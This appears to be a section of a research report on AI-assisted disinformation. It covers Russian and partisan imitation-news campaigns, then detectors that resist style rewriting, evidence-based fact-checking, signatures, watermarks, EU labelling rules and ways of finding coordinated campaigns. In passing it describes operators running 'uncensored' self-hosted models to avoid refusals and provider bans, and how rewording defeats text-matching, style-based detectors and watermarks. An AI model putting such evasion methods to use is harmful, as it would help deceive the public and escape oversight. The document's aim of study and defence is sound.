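### CopyCop and self-hosted models

Within months of the campaign's exposure, several new sites posed as newspapers from other US cities and used AI in the same way. Recorded Future, a cyber threat intelligence company, calls the network behind such sites CopyCop. Others use Microsoft's name for the operation, Storm-1516.

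The CopyCop network launched more than 200 new sites in 2025, according to Euromaidan Press (2025), which cites the technology site *The Register* and links the network to Russian military intelligence and a former Florida sheriff's deputy. Novaknown's *Russia Put 906 Fake Reports Under 163 Real News Brands* (2026) reports that by May 2025 Viginum, the French agency that tracks foreign interference online, had counted more than 290 CopyCop sites carrying articles rewritten by generative AI. Viginum also attributed nearly 80 disinformation campaigns between August 2023 and March 2025 to Storm-1516, according to AFP's *France says dozens of disinformation attacks came from Russia* (2025). The operators of those campaigns used AI to help create realistic profiles and paid amateurs to take part.

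Recorded Future (2025) found that the operators had begun to run language models on their own computers. They were probably writing articles with two "uncensored" versions of Llama-3-8B, a small open model from Meta. Uncensored versions have been altered so that they no longer refuse requests. Refusals do little to stop rewriting anyway, but self-hosting also means that no company can detect the campaign from its requests and ban its account. Llama-3-8B dates from 2024 and was already far behind the best models in 2025, so the network apparently didn't need a strong model to produce acceptable news.

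By September 2025, CopyCop was also impersonating media outlets and targeting Moldova and Armenia ahead of their parliamentary elections. But Recorded Future judged that CopyCop's methods were broadly unchanged, with marginal improvements.

The number of websites a campaign runs doesn't show how many people read them, and the evidence on audience size is mixed. NewsGuard (2025), a company that rates news sources, reported that false claims from Storm-1516 often reach millions of views on social media. But its operators also use deepfake videos and networks of fake accounts on X, so the views can't be credited to articles. Recorded Future's analysts saw at most a handful of views for each social media post that linked to an article from Doppelganger, another Russian campaign, according to the security news site CyberScoop. Those articles scored high on AI-detection tools, though the analysts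 couldn't be certain that a machine had written them.

### Accounts that OpenAI banned

A company that runs a model on its own computers can see what users ask for. Unlike a detector's verdict on a finished article, these requests can reveal what the user intended. OpenAI has published regular reports since 2024 on accounts it banned for abuse.

The latest of these, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), appeared in August. OpenAI had banned a group of accounts from Russia whose users were promoting the International Burke Institute, which describes itself as an expert community based in Israel. News style calls for expert sources, and an institute like this gives a campaign experts to cite in its stories.

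In June, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) described two groups of accounts that probably originated in China. The fuller *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes how users invented personas, including some supposedly based in the US, and generated social media posts for them. They also asked ChatGPT to polish reports on their own work, which described how they tried to avoid exposure. One of the campaigns covered data centers, a topic in the debate over AI.

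These users mostly produced posts and personas, not news articles. This fits a general point in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) that operators typically combine AI with older tools, such as websites and social media accounts, and seldom stay on one platform. A company that sees only the text its model generated may therefore not know where it ended up or whether anybody read it.

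The cases OpenAI publishes are also a selective sample. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) says that a meaningful share of suspicious activity falls in a "gray zone" of requests, such as translating a text or creating a website, that could be innocent or abusive depending on their context. Requests to rewrite a news story belong there too. OpenAI is most likely to catch people who reveal their purpose, for instance by having the model edit their work reports, and it can't see what a group like CopyCop does on its own machines. It also chooses which cases to describe, and a report about banned accounts reflects well on its safeguards.

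### Political sites that imitate local newspapers

Disguised news sites are not confined to foreign campaigns or to one American party. In October 2026, NPR's *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026) described sites that targeted important races for the US House of Representatives. Nobody had established who was behind them. ChatGPT's answers picked up the sites, while Google's products avoided promoting them.

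The disguise and the support for a party are not evidence that the stories were false or machine-written. AI entered the case in how the stories could spread, because a chatbot can repeat a site's version of events to people who never visit it. Those people may not notice that the source is unfamiliar. This would benefit the site's operator whether a person or a machine wrote the stories.

Republican groups have run similar sites whose owners can be identified. In *Dark money group backing Senate Republicans launches network of fake news sites* (2026), Legum traced at least six to One Nation, a political group that doesn't have to name its donors and works closely with the Senate Leadership Fund, the main fundraising committee of Senate Republicans. Legum found the sites through disclosures on their Meta ads, which had cost One Nation between about $199,000 and $275,000. At least one of the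 sites, the *Alaska Navigator*, which calls itself independent, named its owner only in small, faint type at the bottom.

Its article on fentanyl shows how little a site needs to invent. It reported that Senator Dan Sullivan was "leading efforts" against the drug, but its only evidence was one vote for a bill that other people had introduced and that passed with the support of 84 senators. The impression of leadership was misleading, but a program that checked whether the vote took place would find nothing wrong.

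Another of the sites copied a whole story from an Atlanta broadcaster and presented it as its own, much as DC Weekly did before it began using a language model. Legum reports no use of language models on the six sites, and people can write partisan articles in the style of local news without them.

In *Senate GOP's fake news website falsely links Democrat to murder* (2026), Legum describes a later case involving a site that the Senate Leadership Fund controls. An article on the site linked a killing to the release of prisoners in North Carolina under Roy Cooper, the Democratic governor at the time. The killing took place in South Carolina, and the accused man was from that state and had been in prison there. Analyzing the article's prose would not show that the claim is false, because checking it requires court or prison records.

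The practice is older than this election. People associate it mainly with conservative networks, but it has spread across the political spectrum, according to *Star Spangled Media petitioned lawmakers for press status* (*Columbia Journalism Review*, 2024). The article's example is a site that promoted Democratic candidates in districts where a liberal group was active. Information leaked by an advertising portal suggested that the site and the group were connected.

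### Borrowed logos and cloned voices

In the largest recent count of imitation news, NewsGuard found 906 fake reports under the names of 163 real outlets in 21 countries between March 2023 and September 2026, and attributed them to three campaigns with links to the Kremlin. These fakes rely little on prose. According to Novaknown, the operators take a claim that people would ignore from an anonymous account and add a broadcaster's logo and graphics, and sometimes the cloned voice of one of its reporters.

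The fakes most often imitated Euronews (82), followed by the French outlets *Libération* (39), BFM (35) and France 24 (34). One clip from July 2026, which drew millions of views, copied a Euronews programme and used a synthetic voice to claim that $11 million had gone to Zelensky's parents.

The 906 do include written fakes. A story under the name of the French magazine *Le Point* claimed that 20,000 Ukrainian soldiers had deserted after going to France for medical treatment and had joined gangs. NewsGuard puts the number of soldiers sent there for treatment at 6,400, and France 24 counts about 200 transfers to French hospitals. Even this story relied heavily on the magazine's name, so a reader could check it, however well it was written, by asking whether *Le Point* had published it. The magazine said it never had.

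These forgeries still use AI to clone voices. But a campaign that steals a real outlet's logo, and with it the outlet's reputation, has less need to rewrite its stories in the sober prose that makes an unknown site sound like a newsroom. Most experiments with readers removed the outlet's name, which is the cue these campaigns forge.

Other investigations found much the same. CheckFirst's *Operation Overload* describes nearly 600 pieces of falsified content that appeared since September 2024, some of which may also be in NewsGuard's count. The campaign's operators misused the identities of more than 180 people and institutions, counterfeiting logos and imitating journalists' voices. One of their aims was to overload fact-checkers, and they sent more than 700 emails to fact-checkers and others.

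Video also draws the audience that articles often lack. DFRLab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* (2026) documents a network of more than two dozen YouTube channels that imitated news coverage of the war in Ukraine with synthetic hosts and occasionally mixed in invented events. In January 2026, one channel falsely announced the complete destruction of a port in the Ukrainian city of Mykolaiv. The nearly two billion views are for the whole network, so the false videos received only part of them.

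NewsGuard has a commercial interest in these findings. The page for its *Hijacking Trusted Media Brands* advertises reliability ratings of news sources, a database of false claims for AI companies and a service that monitors misinformation about brands. Companies that fear misuse of their name are more likely to buy the last of these. NewsGuard's count also includes 25 fakes that used its own name. None of this makes the count wrong, and other organisations, including Viginum and Euronews, had independently flagged most of the cases that Novaknown describes.

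The claim about growth turned out to be unreliable. NewsGuard's tally for January to June grew from 44 fakes in 2025 to 421 in 2026, and the firm first announced a rise of 850 per cent. It later dropped that headline because its searches in 2025 had been less rigorous. A day after Novaknown reported the correction, *Relatório* (Cardoso, 2026), written for the fact-checking service of the Portuguese news agency Lusa, still described an exponential increase since January.

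### Campaigns that nobody has found

The number of known fakes depends partly on how hard people look, as NewsGuard's correction shows. Even its corrected total of 906, which covers three campaigns over three and a half years, is probably a small share of the fakes that exist. Novaknown reports that Matryoshka, the most prolific of the three campaigns, posts around a dozen fake videos a day. At that pace, it would pass 906 in about eleven weeks, though some of its videos may be reposts or carry no outlet's name.

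Careless operators are also more likely to be discovered. Wack and colleagues could date the change at DC Weekly because its articles still had the original pictures and some of the model's notes. A site that removed both, took its facts from many places and published at a modest pace might look like any small outlet. Known campaigns may therefore make the use of language models for propaganda seem clumsier than it is.

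When two organisations search for influence campaigns independently, the standard way to estimate how many they have both missed is to compare their lists. Suppose one finds 40 campaigns and the other finds 30, with 20 on both lists. The second found half of the first one's campaigns, so it probably found about half of all campaigns, which puts the total at about 60. Together they have found 50, leaving about 10 unknown. But investigators share tips and look for the same mistakes, so their lists overlap more than independent lists would, and the estimate is too low. A campaign that makes none of those mistakes would be missing from both lists.

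It is equally hard to tell whether a known campaign persuaded anybody. A view may come from an automated account, or from a person who laughed at the clip or scrolled past it. DC Weekly's articles raised agreement with their claims in a survey, but the participants had to read them. The yacht story is the clearest case of influence, because members of Congress repeated it while the US was debating aid to Ukraine. But some of them may have done so because it suited a position they already held, and nobody measured their opinions, or those of the people who shared it, before it appeared.

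## Tests of defences that rely less on style

The wire-service story about Millbrook's clock makes the same central claim as the excited post it came from, so a detector that ignored style would classify both the same way. Wu and colleagues used this idea to train a new detector, SheepDog, after finding that thirteen others lost accuracy on restyled stories.

### How SheepDog learns to disregard style

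SheepDog starts from RoBERTa and an ordinary set of labelled articles. For each article, GPT-3.5 writes a calm version and a sensational or emotional one, and both keep the original's label. RoBERTa converts all three versions into lists of numbers, and a small extra network turns each list into a probability that the story is false. Training then adjusts the detector to reduce a total penalty, called the loss, which has three parts:

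L = L_style + L_news + L_attr

L_news is the usual penalty for wrong answers. It compares the prediction for the original article with the correct label. Without it, the detector could make its predictions agree by giving every story the same answer.

L_style penalises disagreement between the versions. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. Suppose SheepDog gives a story a 90 per cent chance of being false in its original wording, but only 30 per cent in the calm version. Measured from the first prediction, the divergence is

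0.9 × ln(0.9 ÷ 0.3) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 ÷ 0.7) ≈ 0.79

It would be 0 if both predictions were 90 per cent. L_style averages this penalty over the calm and sensational versions.

L_attr comes from a second task. GPT-3.5 reads each false training article and lists which of four faults it has: no credible sources, conflict with reputable sources, false or misleading information, or biased opinion. SheepDog must predict the same faults for all three versions, and no faults for a true article. This is meant to direct the detector towards content, but a rewrite can hide some of the faults. For example, the wire-service story about the clock attributes its claim to a baker and drops the suspicion of the town hall. GPT-3.5 also picks the faults without looking anything up.

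SheepDog's training set includes machine-written versions of both true and false stories, so a machine style predicts little about the label. This should help the detector avoid the shortcut that made Su and colleagues' detectors flag true stories that ChatGPT had paraphrased.

The table gives macro F1 scores on the test in which false stories imitate CNN and true ones imitate the *National Enquirer*.

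| Detector | PolitiFact | GossipCop | LUN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RoBERTa, ordinary training | 76.2 | 71.0 | 52.5 |
| SheepDog without the rewritten versions | 76.7 | 71.0 | 53.3 |
| SheepDog without the fault-finding task | 80.7 | 73.7 | 84.8 |
| SheepDog | 81.0 | 74.5 | 85.6 |
| SheepDog with LLaMA2 replacing GPT-3.5 in training | 80.8 | 74.0 | 81.9 |

On LUN, nearly all of SheepDog's 33-point gain comes from training on the rewritten versions, and the fault-finding task adds less than a point. The gains on the other two collections are small, and the 5 points on PolitiFact amount to about four of its 90 test stories. SheepDog did no worse on the original wording, scoring 93.0 on LUN, against RoBERTa's 82.1, and about the same as the best competing detectors on the other two collections. Restyling still lowered its scores by about 7 points on both PolitiFact and LUN.

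GPT-3.5 produced the rewrites for both training and testing, so SheepDog may partly have learned GPT-3.5's own calm and sensational styles. Most of the gain on LUN remained when LLaMA2 produced the training rewrites (last row of the table), which is some reassurance. But both models are several generations old, and rewrites by current models would be a harder test.

SheepDog's resistance also depends on which styles it was trained on. It scored about 86 on LUN when the second version of each training article was always sensational, but about 77 when that version was always emotional. The sensational versions are probably closer to the tabloid style in the test.

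### Training on harder styles and on neutral ones

*Adversarial Style Augmentation via Large Language Model for Robust Fake News Detection* (Park, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes AdStyle, a method meant to avoid this dependence on a few fixed styles. It trains the detector in ten rounds. In each round, a language model proposes new styles, and the program keeps three that confuse the current detector, preserve the meaning of the stories and differ from one another. The detector then trains on stories rewritten in those styles. Some were very odd, including one resembling a horror story, and Park and colleagues think the unfamiliar sentences make the detector robust.

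The tests measured how well each detector separated false stories from true ones, using AUROC averaged over rewrites in the style of four newspapers and tabloids.

| Test stories | Ordinary detector | SheepDog | AdStyle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Political, rewritten by GPT-3.5 | 0.855 | 0.901 | 0.940 |
| Political, rewritten by Google's Gemini-Pro | 0.831 | 0.890 | 0.912 |
| Celebrity, rewritten by GPT-3.5 | 0.845 | 0.867 | 0.872 |
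| COVID-19 posts, rewritten by GPT-3.5 | 0.874 | 0.963 | 0.972 |

GPT-3.5 also wrote AdStyle's training rewrites, so the Gemini-Pro row tests whether the benefit carries over to another model, and it mostly does. AdStyle lost about 3 points, but the ordinary detector lost more than 2, so Gemini-Pro's versions were probably a little harder. AdStyle was most useful when labelled stories were scarce. With a tenth of the political training stories, it reached 0.783, compared with 0.653 for SheepDog. With the full training set, its lead on celebrity stories was negligible.

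A detector that withstands one kind of change may not withstand another. When Tahmasebi and colleagues made false stories more positive and true ones more negative, SheepDog's macro F1 fell from 89.9 to 78.4 on PolitiFact and from 77.1 to 70.6 on GossipCop. Neutral versions of the GossipCop stories affected it far more. It labelled almost everything false, catching 96 per cent of the false stories but passing only 7 per cent of the true ones. This is surprising because SheepDog had trained on neutral versions of true stories. Tahmasebi and colleagues don't explain why it erred in that direction.

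Their own detector, AdSent, is a LLaMA-3.1-8B model trained on news stories after a language model had rewritten every one in a neutral tone. The system rewrites each new story the same way before judging it. If the rewriting worked perfectly, true and false stories would all reach the detector in the same tone, and it would have to use something other than tone to tell them apart.

AdSent scored 87.8 on neutral PolitiFact stories, compared with 83.0 for SheepDog. It scored about 78 on neutral GossipCop stories. It also did better than SheepDog on PolitiFact stories restyled as newspaper and tabloid articles, scoring 84 to 88 against 80 to 82. But part of its lead may come from its LLaMA model, which is larger and newer than SheepDog's RoBERTa. To measure how much, the researchers would need to compare AdSent with the same LLaMA model trained on stories in their original wording.

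Even AdSent would flag mostly true stories on a platform where false ones are rare. On the neutral GossipCop stories, it caught about 72 per cent of the false ones and wrongly flagged about 11 per cent of the true ones. These rates imply that a flag multiplies the odds that a story is false by about 6. The published precision doesn't quite match them and implies a factor of about 4. If one story in 1,000 were false, only about one in 160 to 230 flagged stories would be false.

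### What a detector knows once it ignores style

These methods remove a misleading cue but give the detector no new information about the world. They raise accuracy on restyled stories because the collections contain other patterns, such as subjects and claims that recur in false stories. Wu and colleagues show three versions of a story about cannabis oil as a cure for cancer. SheepDog correctly flagged all three, and its output listed false or misleading information as the main fault. It had no medical evidence, so it was probably relying on similar claims in its training set or on what RoBERTa had learned from general text.

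Such patterns may not hold in other collections. When Tahmasebi and colleagues trained SheepDog on PolitiFact and tested it on LUN, which is also mostly political, it scored 66 on the original wording, compared with 93 when trained on LUN itself. A detector trained to ignore style can evidently still rely on other quirks of its training collection.

Ignoring style does not help a detector judge a new, plausible claim, such as a report that Millbrook council voted to close a footbridge. Checking that claim would require the council's records or someone who was at the vote.

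### Checking claims against evidence

A system that checks evidence picks out the claims in a story, searches for relevant documents, and judges whether they support or contradict the claims. A false story's polished wording then matters much less, as long as the system still recognises the claims.

The simplest of these defences searches a list of known falsehoods. Aldahoul and Zaki (2025), in *Toward a Safer Web*, built such a list from 20,950 headlines that Snopes and PolitiFact had rated as false or something similar. Their system converts a text and the headlines into embeddings, finds the headline closest in meaning, and asks LLaMA-3.1-8B whether the text repeats it. This can catch an old hoax in a new style or another language. A claim that nobody has checked has no match, so the system treats it as factual. The tests couldn't reveal this weakness because the researchers made every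 false test item from a headline on the list.

LiveFact, the monthly test by Xu and colleagues, is built around new events, which need new evidence. For its first edition, the researchers collected 737 events from Google's world news in November 2025, too recent for most models to have seen in training. They also gathered 25,064 pieces of evidence, dated up to three days before each event, on the day, or three days after. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote 4,392 true, false and ambiguous claims about the events, and people checked them.

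LiveFact scores each model against the verdict that eventually proved correct and, separately, against the verdict that the evidence supported at the time. Under the second method, the correct label for a claim that later turned out to be true may be "ambiguous" three days before the event. At that stage 84 per cent of the claims were ambiguous, compared with 34 per cent three days after the event. The table shows results for the second method.

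| Model | Accuracy, 3 days before | Macro F1, 3 days before | Accuracy, 3 days after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.7% | 64.2 | 77.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 68.4% | 53.7 | 80.8% |
| Qwen3-235B, an open model from Alibaba | 66.7% | 54.5 | 82.0% |
| GPT-4o | 74.6% | 55.0 | 74.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 23.7% | 33.5 | 69.4% |
| Answering "ambiguous" every time | 84.2% | 30.5 | 33.9% |

Before the event, no model in the table was as accurate as a program that always answered "ambiguous". The macro F1 is more informative, because it gives equal weight to the few claims that could already be settled. By that measure, GPT-5.2 was clearly the best of these models at distinguishing claims that could be settled from those that could not. Llama-3.3-70B repeatedly declared claims true or false without enough evidence. Three days after the event, even the best models got nearly one claim in five wrong,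 though some of these errors may come from confusing "false" and "ambiguous".

Qwen3-235B has the highest overall average in the paper, 72.4, but that average includes verdicts that models had to give before the event happened. The paper's newest model, GPT-5.2, is from December 2025. Current models are much stronger and probably score higher, but the November 2025 events may now be in their training data, so a fair comparison needs a newer edition.

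Xu and colleagues measure this kind of memorisation by comparing a model's scores on the original claims and on the versions with invented names, then multiplying the drop by the share of verdicts that changed. If a model reasons only from the evidence, its score should barely drop.

LiveFact is easier than real fact-checking in one way, because the models receive the evidence and don't have to find it. But it is harder in another, because the researchers kept only the title, source and date of each web page for copyright reasons, and a headline often leaves out the detail that would decide a claim. The test is also of little use for judging how well models check local news. Most stories about Millbrook would have no world headlines, so the best answer would be that the evidence is insufficient.

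### When the evidence is polluted

A system that searches the web can find the false story itself. If the same operator has put it on several sites, the copies may look like independent confirmation. NPR reported that ChatGPT's answers have already drawn on political sites disguised as local newspapers.

Suppose a checker starts with odds of 1 to 10 that Millbrook's footbridge collapsed, then finds three news sites that report it. Suppose also that an ordinary news site is four times as likely to report the collapse if it happened as if it didn't. If the three reports are independent, they multiply the odds by 4 × 4 × 4 = 64, to 6.4 to 1, a probability of about 86 per cent. If two of the sites copied the third, the three reports together multiply the odds only by 4, and the probability is about 29 per cent. If one campaign runs all three sites and would have published the story whether or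 not it was true, the reports provide no evidence and the probability stays at about 9 per cent.

The checker has to determine which of these cases applies, and the text of the three articles may not show it. A language model can word the story differently for each site. After DC Weekly began rewriting articles with a language model, searches for copied sentences stopped finding the originals. A calm style adds to the problem if the checker treats it as a sign of a reliable source.

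A curated database, like the one Aldahoul and Zaki used, keeps most of this material out but covers much less. They also warn that attackers can tamper with evidence databases, or make a search return irrelevant entries even when the database is accurate. A verdict of "supported" therefore means that the documents the system found agree with the claim. How strongly this indicates that the claim is true depends on where the documents came from.

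### Signed records of origin

A publisher can help by proving which documents are its own. The best-known standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media organisations. The standard defines a record that accompanies a file and can include details of who produced it, the tools they used, and any edits.

The record relies on a digital signature. The publisher's software computes a short fingerprint of the content and signs it with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, and a certificate links that key to the publisher's name. Changing a single word changes the fingerprint, so the check fails.

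A valid signature shows who signed the content and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the content is true. If a Millbrook newspaper signed its report of the council vote, readers could confirm that the report came from the newspaper, but they would still have to trust its reporter. The operators of DC Weekly could have signed every article on their site, including the invented ones.

Signatures are more useful against impersonation. If *Le Point* signed its stories, a fake *Le Point* story about Ukrainian deserters wouldn't carry its signature. But a missing signature is a warning only if readers expect one. Most articles have none, and a signature can disappear when somebody copies the text into a post or takes a screenshot.

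### Watermarks in text

A text watermark marks the output of a particular model. In one common design, the software uses a secret key and the preceding words to choose a set of favoured next tokens, which the model then picks slightly more often. The set changes at every step, so readers don't notice. A program with the key can count the favoured tokens to check for the mark.

Suppose a watermark favours half of all tokens at each step. A 200-token article written without the watermark would have about 100 favoured tokens, give or take 7. A model that picks favoured tokens 70 per cent of the time would produce about 140, which would happen by chance less than one time in ten million. In a 30-token post, the model would produce about 21 favoured tokens instead of 15, which would happen by chance about one time in 50. Watermarks therefore work much better on full articles than on short posts.

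Checking for a watermark can produce far fewer false positives than judging style, but it works only for models whose developers add one. Rewording weakens the watermark, and a group like CopyCop, which runs altered open models on its own computers, has no reason to include one. A missing watermark is therefore weak evidence that a person wrote the text. Finding one shows that a model produced the wording, but not whether the story is true.

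### The EU's transparency duties

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which took effect on 2 August 2026, requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a form that software can read and to make detection possible. Systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply, according to *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Lewis Silkin.

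The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) let providers use techniques such as watermarks, metadata and signed records, alone or in combination. As far as technically feasible, the marks must work reliably across systems and survive ordinary changes and deliberate attacks. The guidelines aren't binding, and a code of practice on marking published in June is voluntary. Cobalt's legal briefing *Digital omnibus on AI* describes the code as a reference point for showing compliance.

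The law exempts systems that only help with standard editing or don't substantially alter the input or its meaning. A company could perhaps argue that this exemption covers style rewriting, since a wire-service version of a false story may keep the meaning while changing nearly every sentence. But the European Commission says the law covers AI-manipulated text as well as text that a model wrote from scratch.

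Whoever uses the system to publish has a separate duty to tell readers when a model generated or manipulated a text that informs the public on a matter of public interest. One of the Commission's examples is a newspaper's AI-generated summary of a human-written article about a town council's decision. The duty doesn't apply to people using AI for purely personal purposes. It also doesn't cover platforms that only host other people's articles, though the Commission encourages them to preserve the marks.

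No label is necessary if a person has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for publishing it. The Commission requires the review to include checking the facts, and a spell-check or a written editorial policy isn't enough. The exception no longer applies if a model makes substantive changes after an editor has approved the text. The public should also be able to find out easily who is responsible and how to contact them.

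This exception is the part of the rules most closely tied to whether a text is true, because it gives a newspaper that wants to avoid the label a reason to check facts. The label itself only discloses that AI was involved, so an accurate AI-written weather warning needs one if nobody has reviewed it, but a falsehood written by a person does not. Kovalchuk (2026), in *Can the EU AI Act’s Transparency Rules Strengthen Democratic Resilience?*, expects the rules to improve transparency and accountability, but not to be enough on their own to deal with wider threats such as foreign interference.

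Labels could become a sign of honesty. Suppose that honest publishers label half of their unreviewed machine-written articles, and campaigns that hide their identity label only one in twenty of theirs. Among such articles, a label would cut the odds that a story came from a campaign to a tenth of what they were, and a missing label would nearly double them. To use a missing label as evidence, a reader would first need an AI-text detector to recognise the article as machine-written, and would then have to find out whether an editor had reviewed it. A campaign could falsely claim that one had.

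## Finding a coordinated campaign across many articles

Labels, watermarks and signatures apply to one article at a time. A campaign publishes many, and investigators have often exposed one by noticing the same sentences in supposedly separate sources. According to *Beyond Disinformation* (2026), methods for detecting coordination assume that genuine users behave somewhat differently from one another online. Two reporters at the same Millbrook council meeting would write different accounts. If five apparently unrelated sites describe the footbridge collapse in the same forty words, somebody probably copied the text.

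### Matching copied text

A program can search for copies by cutting each article into overlapping runs of five words and comparing the runs. The usual measure is the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of runs two articles share divided by the number of distinct runs across both. Two articles with 100 distinct runs each that share 75 of them score 75 ÷ 125, or 0.6.

*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) counted an article as a copy if it scored 0.6 or more. The paper tested this method on two kinds of copy made from 200 news articles. One was a reprint, edited as a client newspaper might edit an agency story, with the credit and opening line removed and the last 30 per cent cut. The other was a language model's rewrite that kept the facts. The method linked 92 per cent of the reprints to their originals and none of the rewrites. It also linked none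 of the rewrites that two other models made of the same articles. The typical reprint scored 0.81 and the typical rewrite about 0.05.

Even when the method works, a match between two sites is mainly a reason for an investigator to check who owns them, not evidence of a campaign. In a sample of 200,000 English-language articles from 2017 to 2019, about 19 per cent had a near-copy at another outlet. Metales and colleagues labelled 150 matching pairs and found that 52 carried the same agency story, 40 came from newspapers with the same owner, 22 were licensed material and 8 repeated a press release. Most of the rest were false matches caused by shared text such as login pages.

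Repeated sentences can still reveal some campaigns. Icard, Vuichard and colleagues (2026) collected 2,646 French articles from 84 sites in the CopyCop network for *Propaganda Forensics*. Nearly 10 per cent shared more than half of their sentences with another article in the set, compared with 2.5 per cent of articles from a mainstream French press group. Other signs are becoming less reliable. *Exposing Pink Slime Journalism* (2025) studied detectors of "pink slime", low-quality articles that pass for local news. The detectors' performance fell by up to 40 per cent once language models had rewritten the articles, and retraining on the rewrites recovered part of the loss.

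### Grouping articles by what they report

A rewrite that keeps a story's claims usually keeps its names and numbers too. Metales and colleagues used this to build a second test, which lists the people, places, dates, amounts and quotations in two reports of the same event and calculates

novelty = items only in the later report ÷ all items in the later report

Under the test, the later report counts as a copy if its novelty is below 0.4. If a report on the Millbrook vote mentions the town, Mill Lane, Tuesday and Anna Reyes, a rewrite with the same four items has a novelty of 0. A second reporter's article with those four items plus a shopkeeper, a repair bill and a reopening date has three new items out of seven, a novelty of 0.43, so it counts as independent.

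The test recognised between 81 and 91 per cent of the rewrites, depending on the model, and wrongly flagged only 1 of 100 independent reports. It recognised 74 per cent when the rewriting model had also invented a few details. But it recognised only 11 of 63 pairs in which journalists had worked from the same source, because journalists usually add material of their own. It also does not take into account what a report says about the names in it, so it treats "the minister confirmed" and "the minister denied" as identical.

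Other systems compare whole passages by meaning. Hanley, Okabe and Durumeric (2025), in *Tracking the Takes and Trajectories of English-Language News Narratives*, collected 29 million articles from 4,076 news sites over 18 months. They split the articles into passages of at most 100 words, converted each one into an embedding, and grouped passages with similar embeddings into about 146,000 stories. A check of 30 groups suggested that about 99 per cent of passages were in the right one. Because each group covers an event as a whole, a report that a bridge collapsed and a report denying it could end up in the same group. The researchers therefore added a program that estimates whether each passage is for or against its subject.

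Cotroneo, Natella and Orbinato (2025), in *Elevating Cyber Threat Intelligence against Disinformation Campaigns with LLM-based Concept Extraction*, try to link articles to particular campaigns. They argue that an operator can replace a web address in minutes but can't easily give up its message. A small language model reduces each article to statements of who did what, such as (the bridge, killed, two people), and another program matches these to known campaigns. On 12,155 articles from 43 campaigns, matching by words identified the right campaign 56 per cent of the time, compared with 67.5 per cent for matching by meaning and 94 per cent for a model trained on the campaigns.

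That last figure probably overstates how well the method works. The collection includes both health advice and election hoaxes, so recognising an article's subject makes it much easier to recognise its campaign. The trained model can also only choose among campaigns that somebody has already found.

A new campaign may not repeat itself within the collection that investigators have. *From Repetition to Recognition* (Upravitelev, Solopova and colleagues, 2026) compared systems that extract claims from texts and summarise related ones as narratives. Systems that cluster similar claims need repetition, and in a collection with two main topics they could reduce one topic to 2 per cent of the output. Systems that link claims in a network kept both topics, and between 30 and 62 per cent of their narratives rested on a single claim. Two annotators, who didn't know how often each narrative occurred,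 still recognised many of the single-claim ones as disinformation, evidently because they knew the stories from elsewhere. Someone who knows that similar reports have appeared in other towns might therefore recognise an isolated false report about Millbrook's bridge as part of a campaign more easily than a program that has only the local news.

### A test with planted campaigns

Investigators rarely know every member of a real campaign, so it is hard to measure how many a method misses. Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026), in *TeleTwin*, avoided this problem by planting invented campaigns in their own copy of data from 195 public Telegram channels that covered the wars in Gaza and Iran in 2025. They posted nothing to Telegram itself. Each campaign had 5 to 20 invented channels, which pushed a fictional story one to four times a day and published ordinary posts as cover.

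The table gives the AUROC for separating campaign channels from real ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| What the detector looks for | When the campaign shows this pattern | When it doesn't, or shows it weakly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The same text within an hour | 1.00 | 0.36–0.53 |
| The same link within an hour | 1.00 | Uninformative |
| Posts in the same two minutes | 0.95–0.97 | 0.42–0.54 |
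| Similar words within six hours | 0.86–0.93, for reworded posts with distinctive names | 0.74–0.80, for vague rumours |
| Similar meaning within six hours | 1.00, for four campaign posts a day | 0.87–0.94, for one vague post a day |

Comparing meaning found every busy campaign, even when half of its channels wrote in Russian and half in English. Despite good scores for quiet campaigns, an analyst who checked the ten most suspicious channels would have found at most one from such a campaign, because real channels far outnumber campaign ones.

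Lowering the threshold to catch 80 per cent of the channels in the hardest quiet campaign meant wrongly flagging about 17 per cent of the real ones. The detector wrongly flagged 30 per cent of the channels devoted to alternative views of geopolitics and 2 per cent of the Palestinian and Arab ones, but none of the eight Israeli ones. Some groups are too small for exact comparisons, but the pattern makes sense, because the channels flagged most often relay the same sources and therefore look alike. A platform that removed channels on this evidence would remove a much larger share of real channels from some political communities than from others.

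### Twenty articles instead of one

An AI-text detector also becomes more useful when there are many articles to check. Suppose that a detector flags 60 per cent of the articles on a campaign's site and 10 per cent of those on an ordinary site, which is close to the 9 per cent that Pangram flagged in American newspapers in 2025. A single flag makes it only six times as likely that the article came from the campaign's site. Over 20 articles, the campaign's site would collect 12 flags on average and the ordinary site 2. If p is the share of a site's articles that the detector flags, the chance of at least seven flags is

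P = Σ C(20, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(20 − k), for k from 7 to 20

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k articles out of 20. The result is 99.4 per cent for the campaign's site and 0.24 per cent for the ordinary one, so crossing the threshold multiplies the odds by about 400. If 10 sites out of 10,000 belonged to campaigns, the test would pick out nearly all of the 10 and about 24 ordinary sites. An investigator could look at 34 sites by hand.

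The calculation assumes that the flags on a site are independent, which is often false. Suppose the 10 per cent false positive rate comes from the detector flagging every article on one ordinary site in ten because of its house style. Checking twenty articles from a site would then give no more information than checking one, and 10 per cent of ordinary sites would cross the threshold. Dependence weakens the many-sample theorem in the same way.

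It also assumes that ordinary sites all have about the same rate and that rates stay stable. The American audit found a rate of 31 per cent for articles in languages other than English, and a newspaper with that rate would cross the threshold 43 per cent of the time. If a campaign switched to a model whose articles the detector flagged only 25 per cent of the time, the test would catch about one in five of its sites.

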